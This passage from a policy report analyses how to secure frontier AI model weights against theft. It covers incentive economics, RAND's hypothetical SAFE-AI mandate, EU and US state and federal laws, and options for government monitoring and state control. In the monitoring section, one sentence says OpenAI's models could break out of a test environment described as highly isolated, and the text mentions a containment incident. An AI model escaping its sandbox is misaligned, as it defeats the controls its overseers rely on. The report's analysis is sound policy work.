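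### How a common floor changes the race

Developers compete to release the most capable model, and security takes time and money. A company that invests in security when its competitors don't may fall behind. Mitch and colleagues call the result a "race to the bottom", in which each company underinvests because it expects the others to do so.

The earlier example of a safeguard that costs a company $50 million a year and saves it $30 million in losses can show how this works. Add a rival in the same position. Suppose each company's safeguard also saves the other $30 million, because a stolen model would become a cheap competitor to both. Suppose too that a company that adopts the safeguard alone releases its models later and loses $40 million in profit to its rival. With these invented figures, the yearly results in millions of dollars are:

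| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts it** | Company +10, rival +10 | Company −60, rival +70 |
| **Company does not** | Company +70, rival −60 | Company 0, rival 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $60 million better off without the safeguard. Both companies therefore go without it, although each would gain $10 million if both adopted it. A law can get both to adopt the safeguard if the penalty each expects for breaking the law exceeds $60 million a year. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a regulator that catches half of all violators would need a fine of more than $120 million.

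This reasoning explains why a company might ask the government to regulate it, but it has limits. A US law does not bind a developer in China, which would keep whatever advantage it gains from weaker security. And if a theft from one company did little harm to the other, the rule would leave both poorer, and the case for it would rest entirely on the harm to the public.

### The parts of a mandate

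A security mandate has to specify which companies it covers, what they must do, how compliance will be checked, and what happens if they don't comply. It also needs an agency with the legal power and staff to run it.

Most proposals for AI decide whom the rules cover by the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this before the model exists, which is useful because the weights need protection from the first day. But it is a rough guide to danger. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less computing, and distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little. Other proposals use revenue or spending, which spares small companies but could miss a startup with a dangerous model. There are few frontier developers compared with the thousands of organizations that some security regulators oversee,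 and Mitch and colleagues think this would let an AI regulator deal with each company more directly.

A prescriptive standard specifies the measures a company must take, such as a particular way of encrypting the weights. Inspectors can check it easily, and companies know what the law expects of them. An outcome-based standard specifies only the result, which suits a young industry with few settled practices. But nobody can observe the result directly, since a company that has detected no theft may be secure or may have failed to notice one. Regulators who apply an outcome-based standard to AI companies therefore need indirect evidence of security, and the most convincing evidence is a failed attack by skilled testers. Many regimes combine the two kinds of standard and demand more of organizations that pose greater risks.

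The cheapest way to verify that companies meet a security standard is to have them certify themselves. Regulators can also ask for regular reports and spot-check them, audit documents remotely, send inspectors to the site, or run automated scans. Each of these methods gives the regulator better evidence than the one before it and takes more of the company's time.

Regulators can fine a company, withdraw a license or contract, or publish its failures. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, they usually gave a company time to correct a problem first and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or willful violations. The nuclear regulator can revoke an operator's license, but US AI developers do not need a general license to train a model. An AI law would therefore have to rely on fines or create a new power to stop the work.

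### RAND's SAFE-AI, from registration to suspension

Mitch and colleagues turned these parts into a hypothetical law called SAFE-AI, the most detailed design for a US security mandate. (The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, is a different proposal.) Congress would convert CAISI into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to make major decisions, and the Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules.

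A developer would first register its model through a secure portal, stating what type of model it is, roughly how many operations its training took and where the computing came from. The institute would then place the developer in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ | Plan for defense against nation-states; regular audits, government attack tests and continuous reporting |
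| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan for meeting the baseline measures; yearly audit |
| 3 (low risk) | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration; baseline measures; self-certification |

For scale, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and would fall in the middle tier.

A developer that has just trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, falls into Tier 1 and has to examine the weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers. It then writes a security plan that shows how it will meet the prescriptive baseline and the outcome-based standards. The institute reviews the plan, and inspectors visit to compare it with what the company does. They interview engineers and executives, check who can enter which rooms and walk through the process for training a model.

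After approval, the company sends the institute regular scans of its network and a quarterly report on lesser problems, including failed intrusions, and on how quickly its staff noticed them. If someone breaks into a critical system or steals data, the company must report it within 72 hours of discovery. Red teams from the NSA or CISA occasionally attack its systems. Employees can report violations to the regulator confidentially, and the law protects them from retaliation.

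Suppose an inspector finds that dozens of employees can copy the weights without anyone noticing. The institute issues a corrective action plan with a deadline, for example 30 days for a critical failure or 90 days for a moderate one, and checks progress every month. If the company fixes the problem in time, it returns to good standing without a fine. If it does not, the fines begin:

| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
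|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents; late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core safeguards in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure or willful negligence | From $10 million, plus for instance $5 million a day until the company fixes it |

For repeated or severe violations, the institute can also halt the training or release of frontier models until the company deals with the problem, and it can name the company in an annual blacklist.

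The critical fine would reach $60 million after ten days, enough to cancel the gain from skipping the safeguard in the example above if the company were certain to get caught. But Mitch and colleagues would cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, and they suggest 2 percent. With that cap, a company with less than $3 billion in annual revenue could never owe $60 million. A company with $5 billion would reach its limit of $100 million after 18 days, and further delay would not add to its fines. So for a company determined to hold out, the power to stop training matters more than the fines.

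SAFE-AI's security requirements are less ambitious than their wording suggests. The sample outcome-based standard calls for keeping "sophisticated nation-state actors" away from the weights, but Mitch and colleagues say in a footnote that these standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, so SAFE-AI would not require SL5. This is sensible, since a regulator could hardly fine companies for missing a level that RAND thought no developer could reach. But even the strictest option in RAND's comparison therefore leaves the hardest problem, reaching SL5, to cooperation.

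SAFE-AI probably requires too much of the smallest developers. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the prescriptive baseline could match SL3, and their table applies the baseline to all three tiers. The lowest tier has no lower limit, so a university group training a small general-purpose model would have to guard it against industrial spies. A real law would need an exemption or a much lighter baseline for that tier. It would also need the technical standards, which Mitch and colleagues expect NIST to supply but repeatedly qualify with "when developed".

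### Laws that already apply to developers

Some laws now mention the security of model weights, but they differ in what they require. The European Union has gone furthest toward requiring companies to reach a certain level of security. California and New York instead require companies to publish a plan or report a breach, and let them decide how secure to be.

**European Union.** Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold for SAFE-AI's top tier. The duty began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach it. Developers of models already on the market before the duty began have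 until August 2027 to comply.

The word "adequate" is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies some of what it requires. A company that signs the Code sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This roughly corresponds to SL3. The company then adopts a list of measures, including background checks for staff who can reach the weights and independent security reviews. It may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, so the Code combines prescriptive and outcome-based standards much as SAFE-AI does. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that their security is adequate.

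California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. Developers must follow their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't.

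This makes a company's promises enforceable, which partly answers the complaint that companies weaken their promises under competitive pressure. But the company still decides what to promise, and enforcement gives it a new reason to promise little. It is easier to prove that a company broke a specific commitment, such as a limit on how many people can access the model weights, than a vague one.

California's reporting duty is also narrow. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and kept it for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision.

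As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
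| Required level of security | "Adequate"; the Code of Practice adds detail | None; the company sets its own | None; the company sets its own |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
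| Regulator's powers began | August 2026 | January 2026 | Begin January 2027 |

A large developer could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense. In the two-company example, it would barely change the calculation. Under the European maximum, a company with $5 billion in worldwide revenue could owe $150 million, more than SAFE-AI's cap would allow.

A company can use the same document under both kinds of law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework in California and the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU Code. California judges the company against the document itself, while in Europe the document describes how the company meets a separate standard, and the Commission can decide that the company's efforts fall short.

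### Security provisions in the bills before Congress

No federal law sets a minimum level of security for model weights. The Commerce Department has used export law to control some of them. Mills (2026) reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that in June the department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. Export controls limit where a company may send a model, but they don't specify how it must protect the model from theft.

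The main attempt at a broader law started in June 2026 with a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a framework that covered the cybersecurity of their model weights, hire licensed outside auditors, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The draft would also have extended the 2015 sharing law until 2035, so its sponsors evidently saw no conflict between binding rules and voluntary cooperation. It would also have had the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, check whether the existing protections for model weights were good enough.

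The bipartisan AI draft would have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". If a federal security minimum also bars states from requiring more, a weak federal law could leave model weights less protected than before.

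Obernolte introduced a revised and narrower bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the bill is known, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as the developer gets bigger:

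| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties that affect security |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report incidents, including theft of weights |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

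The bill's definition of a large developer would cover a well-funded startup with few customers, which California's revenue test would miss. But the government could only raise the bill's thresholds, not lower them. Under the bill, officials must consider improvements in training efficiency when they review the thresholds, but those improvements would let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold and cover those models.

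The July text comes closer to a security mandate than California's law because companies would not fully control their own frameworks. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including the part on protecting nonpublic weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The strength of these requirements would depend on the under secretary, who could require every framework to provide for defense against insiders or merely to include a section on the subject.

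Under the bill, an outside auditor checks each year whether a company follows its framework. The largest companies also need an outside licensed body to judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result.

The bill defines "good enough" as protection sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. RAND's security levels depend on which attackers the defenses can stop, so the same defenses reach the same level however useful the model is. Under the bill's test, a very useful model could pass with weaker security than a less useful one that carried the same risk. The test also covers only catastrophes, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework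 has to cover the model's weights, but the bill doesn't separately protect research secrets, so a company could lose the techniques behind its next model without breaking the law.

The July text has stronger reporting rules than both the June draft and California's law. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone had accessed its weights without authorization, altered them or taken them, even if no one had been harmed. Only officials who need the information would see the report. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million for each day they continued. At that maximum, a company's fines would reach the $60 million in the two-company example after 60 days.

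The Hugging Face incident became public just before the FRONTIER Act was introduced and soon led to a proposal to widen the bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted it to cover model containment. A containment rule could also help against theft, because an intruder would find it harder to take data out of a network that a model cannot leave.

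Trahan has since revised the bill. The AI news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, although it would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. It therefore falls well short of SAFE-AI on who sets the minimum. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Transformer also described, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. But a thief can take a model while the company is still training or testing it, so approval before release would come too late to protect it unless the reviewers also examined how the company had stored the weights during development.

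### What OpenAI and advocacy groups are asking for

Some support for binding rules comes from companies that would have to follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to enact safety and security requirements. The company said its investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed why the whole industry needed stronger standards. This statement went against OpenAI's interest because the failure was its own, but an industry-wide rule would also make its competitors pay for the remedy.

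OpenAI asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the services that host and run models, the organizations that offer them to the public, and users. Including the hosts would close a gap in SAFE-AI, which regulates developers. A cloud company that runs a model for customers may hold a copy of its weights, and a thief needs only one copy. But the more groups share responsibility, the more easily each can blame another after a breach, so a law that takes this approach would have to specify who is responsible for protecting the weights at each stage.

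OpenAI's blueprint, published on October 21, favors writing rules in stages. Governments would start with safeguards that already have broad agreement and strengthen them as they learn more and models improve. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that threats change faster than laws. But the first rules would require little that careful companies don't already do, and protection against state attackers would depend on later rules that might never be written.

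Advocacy groups are less willing to let the companies shape the standards. In September 2026, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They were concerned mainly with what AI models might do, and only partly with theft. But their demand addresses the weakness of the California model, which is that a company writes the rules it must then obey.

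*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a way for the government to write security standards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the scale within six months. The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

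Such a scale would base a model's level on what it can do, which would fix one fault of thresholds based on computing power. It would also give developers a common standard for how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protection, which each developer now decides for itself. The six-month deadline looks optimistic for the top of the scale, where RAND's experts could not agree on what would work. Agencies could settle the lower levels much sooner, and even a rule at SL3 would require protection against insiders.

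## The case for government monitoring of AI companies

Even under a strict legal standard, officials learn about a company's security mostly from the company's own documents and inspectors' visits. Supporters of monitoring want officials to watch the company's systems, staff or security work directly, to find weaknesses before an intruder does. A government could add monitoring to a legal standard, or monitor without a standard if the company agrees.

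When an intelligence agency warns a company about attackers who work for a state, the details it cuts to protect a source may be the ones that would have revealed the intruder. If officials ran sensors on the company's network, they could load those details into the sensors and search for the attacker without telling the company what they were looking for. Companies cannot buy this service because it depends on secret intelligence.

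Officials who read only documents also miss much of what goes wrong. An official who read that OpenAI's test environment was "highly isolated" would not have learned that its models could break out. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model too early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. A group of unauthorized users also reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic released it to a small set of partners. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. Still, Anthropic's written security plan could have been sound the whole time, so reading it might not have revealed any of these lapses.

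The twenty organizations that wrote to Senate leaders in September also complained that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies follow best practices or even their own security commitments (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

Finding weaknesses quickly matters because nobody can recall a stolen model. A fine comes after the theft, and a duty to report breaches has no effect until the company notices one. If a weakness appears at a random moment between yearly audits, it stays open for six months on average before the next audit. Monthly checks would reduce that to about two weeks. Continuous monitoring could reduce it to hours, but only for weaknesses that the monitoring can detect.

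A government that knows little about a company may also overreact when alarmed. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of government action. LawAI, a legal research institute, takes no position on whether the Commerce Department was right to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, but it criticizes the process, in which officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes. Officials who already worked with the company might have had milder options. However, the dispute was about a vulnerability in a model, so it is better evidence for monitoring models than for monitoring the company's defenses.

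Private auditors could solve some of these problems, for example by visiting more than once a year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security at the leading companies. But an auditor paid by a company has a reason to keep its client happy. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system. The strongest reason to involve officials is still their access to secret intelligence, which private auditors don't have.

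### From required reports to security run by the state

Monitoring can mean anything from reading a company's reports to running its security. These are the main forms, from the least intrusive to the most:

| Form | What officials see | What they may order | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reports | What the company knows and writes down | More detail or a correction | Some secrecy and staff time |
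| Government penetration tests | What skilled attackers could reach during the test | Repairs, if a law allows it | Control over when and how the government attacks it |
| Staff vetting | Employees' records, finances and foreign contacts | Removal of a person from sensitive work | The final say over who does certain jobs |
| Network sensors | Traffic and traces of known attackers | Often nothing, though some sensors can block traffic | Some privacy for staff and perhaps customers |
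| Officials stationed inside | Daily practice, systems and records | Fixes, or a halt ordered by their agency | Most of its secrecy toward the government |
| Security run by the state | Everything that bears on security | Any security measure | Control of its buildings, networks and access rules |

The law that authorizes the monitoring determines what officials may order. An official who can only observe has to persuade the company to act, or ask an agency that can compel it.

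President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from models that they used only internally, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive reports. But each extra recipient would give spies another place to look for an account of a developer's weaknesses.

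Penetration tests reveal weaknesses that the company doesn't know about. CISA and the NSA offer free tests to some organizations, but the organization has to request them and can agree on limits in advance. Under compulsory monitoring, the agency would choose the time and the target, and the regulator would read the results. The tests would be more realistic, but a company that fears punishment may help the testers as little as the law allows. The government would also have to protect the testers' list of working ways to reach the model weights.

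Compulsory vetting would take the final decision on some staff away from the company. An agency might bar a researcher for reasons it could not disclose, and the company could not then contest the decision. People with US security clearances must also report foreign travel, certain foreign contacts and outside work that could create a conflict. Such a rule would have required Linwei Ding to declare his secret work for companies in China. Ding would probably have lied, but investigators could have acted on the lie before they could prove a theft.

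Sensors would be particularly useful for protecting model weights, because the files are so large that copying them out causes an unusual flow of data. The NSA already offers defense contractors a simple filter that checks the internet addresses their computers try to reach and blocks known malicious ones. *After Mythos*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends extending the NSA's industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights, for voluntary threat detection and analysis.

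A network sensor would do much less to protect research secrets, because an employee can reveal an idea in conversation. Sensors could help against distillation, but only if they covered customers' questions and the answers they get. The government could then read the private conversations of a very large number of people. Limiting sensors to the systems that store and train models would avoid most of this problem, but would leave companies to deal with distillation themselves.

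Officials stationed inside a company can notice problems that sensors don't record, such as engineers sharing a password because the approved procedure is too slow, and ask about them the same day. If the state ran security itself, government staff would issue badges, manage networks and decide who could access the model weights, while the company continued to direct the research. Security and research would be hard to separate, because restricting who can see a model also restricts who can work on it.

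### Three working models

The US government already closely monitors companies in defense, nuclear power and banking. Officials have a different kind of access in each industry, and a different legal basis for it.

A defense contractor that wants to hold classified information needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency first checks who owns and controls the company. If foreign investors have too much influence, the agency can demand changes, such as appointing directors whom the government approves. Senior managers and all employees who will handle classified material need personal clearances.

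The contractor then handles most of the daily security work. It appoints a security officer and an official in charge of insider threats, inspects itself every year, and reports suspicious contacts and break-ins. Government representatives periodically review its security and rate it on a scale from unsatisfactory to superior. They must also authorize each computer system before it processes classified information. If a contractor fails badly, the agency can withdraw the contractor's clearance, which cuts it off from classified work.

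A separate body, the Defense Contract Management Agency, places staff inside some contractors' factories. They mainly check quality, cost and delivery, so this is not a precedent for monitoring how a company protects its secrets.

**Nuclear plants.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigns resident inspectors, usually two or more, to each operating nuclear power plant. They have offices on site and, as soon as they ask, may go anywhere a regular employee may. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector is on the way. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend meetings and read the plant's own log of problems. The NRC has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

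Resident inspectors concentrate on reactor safety. Specialists from elsewhere in the NRC inspect physical and computer security and have long overseen mock armed attacks on the plants. The NRC grades each finding by color from green to red, and worse grades bring more inspections. The commission can order a reactor to shut down, but a resident inspector does not run the plant or give its operators instructions.

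The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assign dedicated teams of examiners to the largest banks. Many examiners have desks in the bank's offices. They can demand almost any record and question any manager, and they look at computer security as well as loans. When they find a problem, they typically send the bank a written notice, and the board must make sure the problem is corrected. If it isn't, the regulators can fine the bank, remove executives or limit the bank's growth.

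Two legal protections make this degree of access easier for banks to accept and give them less reason to hide embarrassing memos from examiners. Examiners' reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. A bank that shows examiners its lawyers' advice can also still withhold that advice from people who sue it. AI companies would need the same protections, because the 2015 sharing law covers only information about threats and defenses, and examiners might read more than that.

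### How AI companies differ

In all three industries, a company accepts monitoring in return for something it needs from the government. A contractor needs classified work, a nuclear operator needs a license, and a bank needs its charter and deposit insurance. A US developer can train a frontier model without any of these. Some developers work on classified networks, but the contractor rules cover the systems that handle classified data, not the much larger ones where they train their commercial models. An agency can't simply declare the weights classified either, because outside a few fields such as nuclear weapons, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

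Inspectors of AI companies would also have more trouble detecting theft than inspectors of nuclear plants or banks. Nuclear operators can detect a loss by counting and weighing their fuel, and banks by balancing their accounts, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to rely on access logs, which a skilled intruder may be able to alter. Their approval could also be out of date within a week, because engineers at an AI company may change the software around a model several times a day, whereas a reactor's layout changes slowly under formal procedures.

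The contractor model's citizenship rule would be a poor fit for the AI workforce. Its ownership rules could also cause problems, since several developers have raised money from foreign state funds. Developers also rent data centers from cloud companies, so an inspector at a developer's headquarters would be far from many copies of the weights.

The small number of frontier developers makes monitoring easier. The defense program covers more than 10,000 sites, and there are nuclear plants at just over 50. If there are about five frontier developers, as Khan counts them, a government could afford a large expert team for each one. The difficulty would be finding suitable people, and officials might still do the work badly or abuse their access.

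### Evaluators, examiners and what a president can do alone

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) comes closest of any bill to stationing officials inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft soon afterwards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a bill with mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules.

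Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would embed government evaluators inside companies to test each model before the company used it, even internally. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave such checks to independent organizations. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

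The evaluators' stated job is to test models. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the account by Hashim and colleagues includes checking how a company protects its weights among their tasks, so the SAFE AI Act does not count as a plan for monitoring security. It could still help indirectly. Officials testing a model before internal use would need access to the company's systems, and might notice careless practices there while the model was still secret and its theft would harm the developer most. But they would have no clear duty to look for an intruder, and a thief could also get in through their accounts and computers unless the company and the government secured them well.

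The November 2026 paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a model was being built, and test whether those safeguards matched the model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse. The paper limits their work to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions.

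The paper names no author and reads more like a political platform than a technical design. It cites the oversight of banks, nuclear plants and weapons factories as precedents, but officials have different powers in each. Bank examiners can require a board to correct a problem, while a resident nuclear inspector mostly observes and reports. The paper says its examiners would "identify and address" risks, but not whether they could order a company to move its weights or stop a training run. The exclusion of business decisions would also be hard to maintain. Keeping a model on an isolated network, for example, is a security measure, but it is also a business decision because it could delay the model's release by months.

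In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) direct their proposals to the White House instead of Congress. They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. This goes further than the usual case for cooperation, which leaves that decision to the company. Feldman, the lead author, has a link to one of the companies concerned, as a Just Security biography mentions a planned summer on OpenAI's legal policy team.

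Without a new law, a president can have agencies offer help, set conditions in federal contracts, and place sensors or officials inside companies that agree to it. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies, but using it to station federal staff inside an unwilling company would invite a lawsuit that the government might well lose.

The terms of monitoring by agreement may also stay secret, a problem the three older models mostly avoid. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's system for reviewing AI models a de facto license and points out that the government had still not published its framework in October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If security monitoring developed the same way, companies would have trouble knowing the limits of officials' powers, and Congress would find it hard to check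 whether officials had stayed within them.

### Arguments for state control

A few people go further and argue that the state should direct frontier development itself, or at least house it. Their security argument is that a company that accepted the isolation, staff vetting and travel limits that SL5 may require would already work much like a weapons laboratory, and the government would already be guarding it. On this view, formal control would add little intrusion and would make clear who was responsible.

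Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government project would take over by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect such powerful models from a determined foreign state. The essays allow for arrangements short of outright nationalization, such as a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies.

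Control would also end the race that discourages investment in security. In the earlier two-company example, a single owner would consider the gains and losses of both companies and adopt the safeguard at each, for a total gain of $20 million a year. But a law with a large enough fine would achieve the same result.

Partial control could take several forms. The Hoover Institution (2024) outlined a "historic public-private partnership" that would cover money, land, electric power, security standards and the defense of data centers and networks. It also raised possible limits on how companies integrate with one another or with their suppliers. Another model is Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs. Under a similar arrangement, an AI company could work on a government site and keep its own managers, while the state managed physical security and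 the networks.

A Senate bill has raised the possibility of full government control of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the program would have to start within 90 days, and companies that refused to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, points out in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the bill leaves even nationalization "on the table" as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

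The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is mainly about what AI systems might do, and it could make model theft easier. If several developers sent their model weights to one department, an intruder there could steal all of them. Evaluators could avoid this risk by testing the models on the developers' own secured machines, which officials stationed inside a company could do.

State control would not keep secrets safe by itself. Los Alamos developed the first atomic bomb under military guard, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its design to the Soviet Union. Unlike bombs, frontier models also have paying customers around the world, and to serve them a developer has to keep copies of the weights in many data centers connected to the internet. A state project could isolate its research and unreleased models, but it would have to leave the copies that serve customers within reach of attackers or give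 up most of the revenue that funds the work.

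## Do AI companies have enough reason to protect themselves?

The case for any new rule or inspector is weaker if AI companies would protect themselves well without it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, and the bodies that set them up believed market forces were not enough in their industries. AI companies might be different, because thieves would be stealing the same thing the companies sell.

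### The case for trusting the market

A rival with a copy of a developer's weights could sell the same model without having paid to train it. The model and the research behind it may be worth billions of dollars, so the developer has an obvious reason to guard them. A serious breach could also damage its reputation and drive away customers who send it confidential documents. The leading developers are rich enough to hire very good security staff. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that companies do too little, but agrees that they have real incentives to protect their models.

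AI companies have the strongest financial incentive to protect their models from thieves who want to compete with them. A company keeps its own copy of a stolen model, so it loses money only if the thief takes its customers or the news gets out. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model for breaking into computer networks isn't interested in the customers and would want to keep the theft secret, so the company might suffer no measurable loss.

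### How much security a company would buy for itself

The standard model of this decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In a simplified form, a company would lose L if someone stole a certain piece of information. If it spends z on extra security, the chance of a theft is S(z), which falls as z rises. The company chooses z to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

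expected cost = S(z) × L + z

It should keep spending until one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with its present security has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights over some period. If it spends another z million dollars, the chance falls to

S(z) = 0.2 / (1 + 0.01z)

The first $100 million halves the risk to 10 percent, but the next $100 million lowers it only to 6.7 percent. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, its total expected cost is lowest when (1 + 0.01z)² = 10, which gives spending of about $216 million and a 6.3 percent chance of theft. The company accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. A company can therefore spend the right amount for itself and still suffer a breach, so a breach alone doesn't prove neglect.

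Without extra security, this company would lose $1 billion on average (20 percent of $5 billion), and it spends less than 22 percent of that. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of S(z), the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. For curves shaped like the one in the example, the limit is 25 percent.

The 37 percent result holds only if more spending always lowers the risk, each further dollar lowers it by less, and no amount removes it completely. The company must also be able to buy security in small pieces, without a large initial cost.

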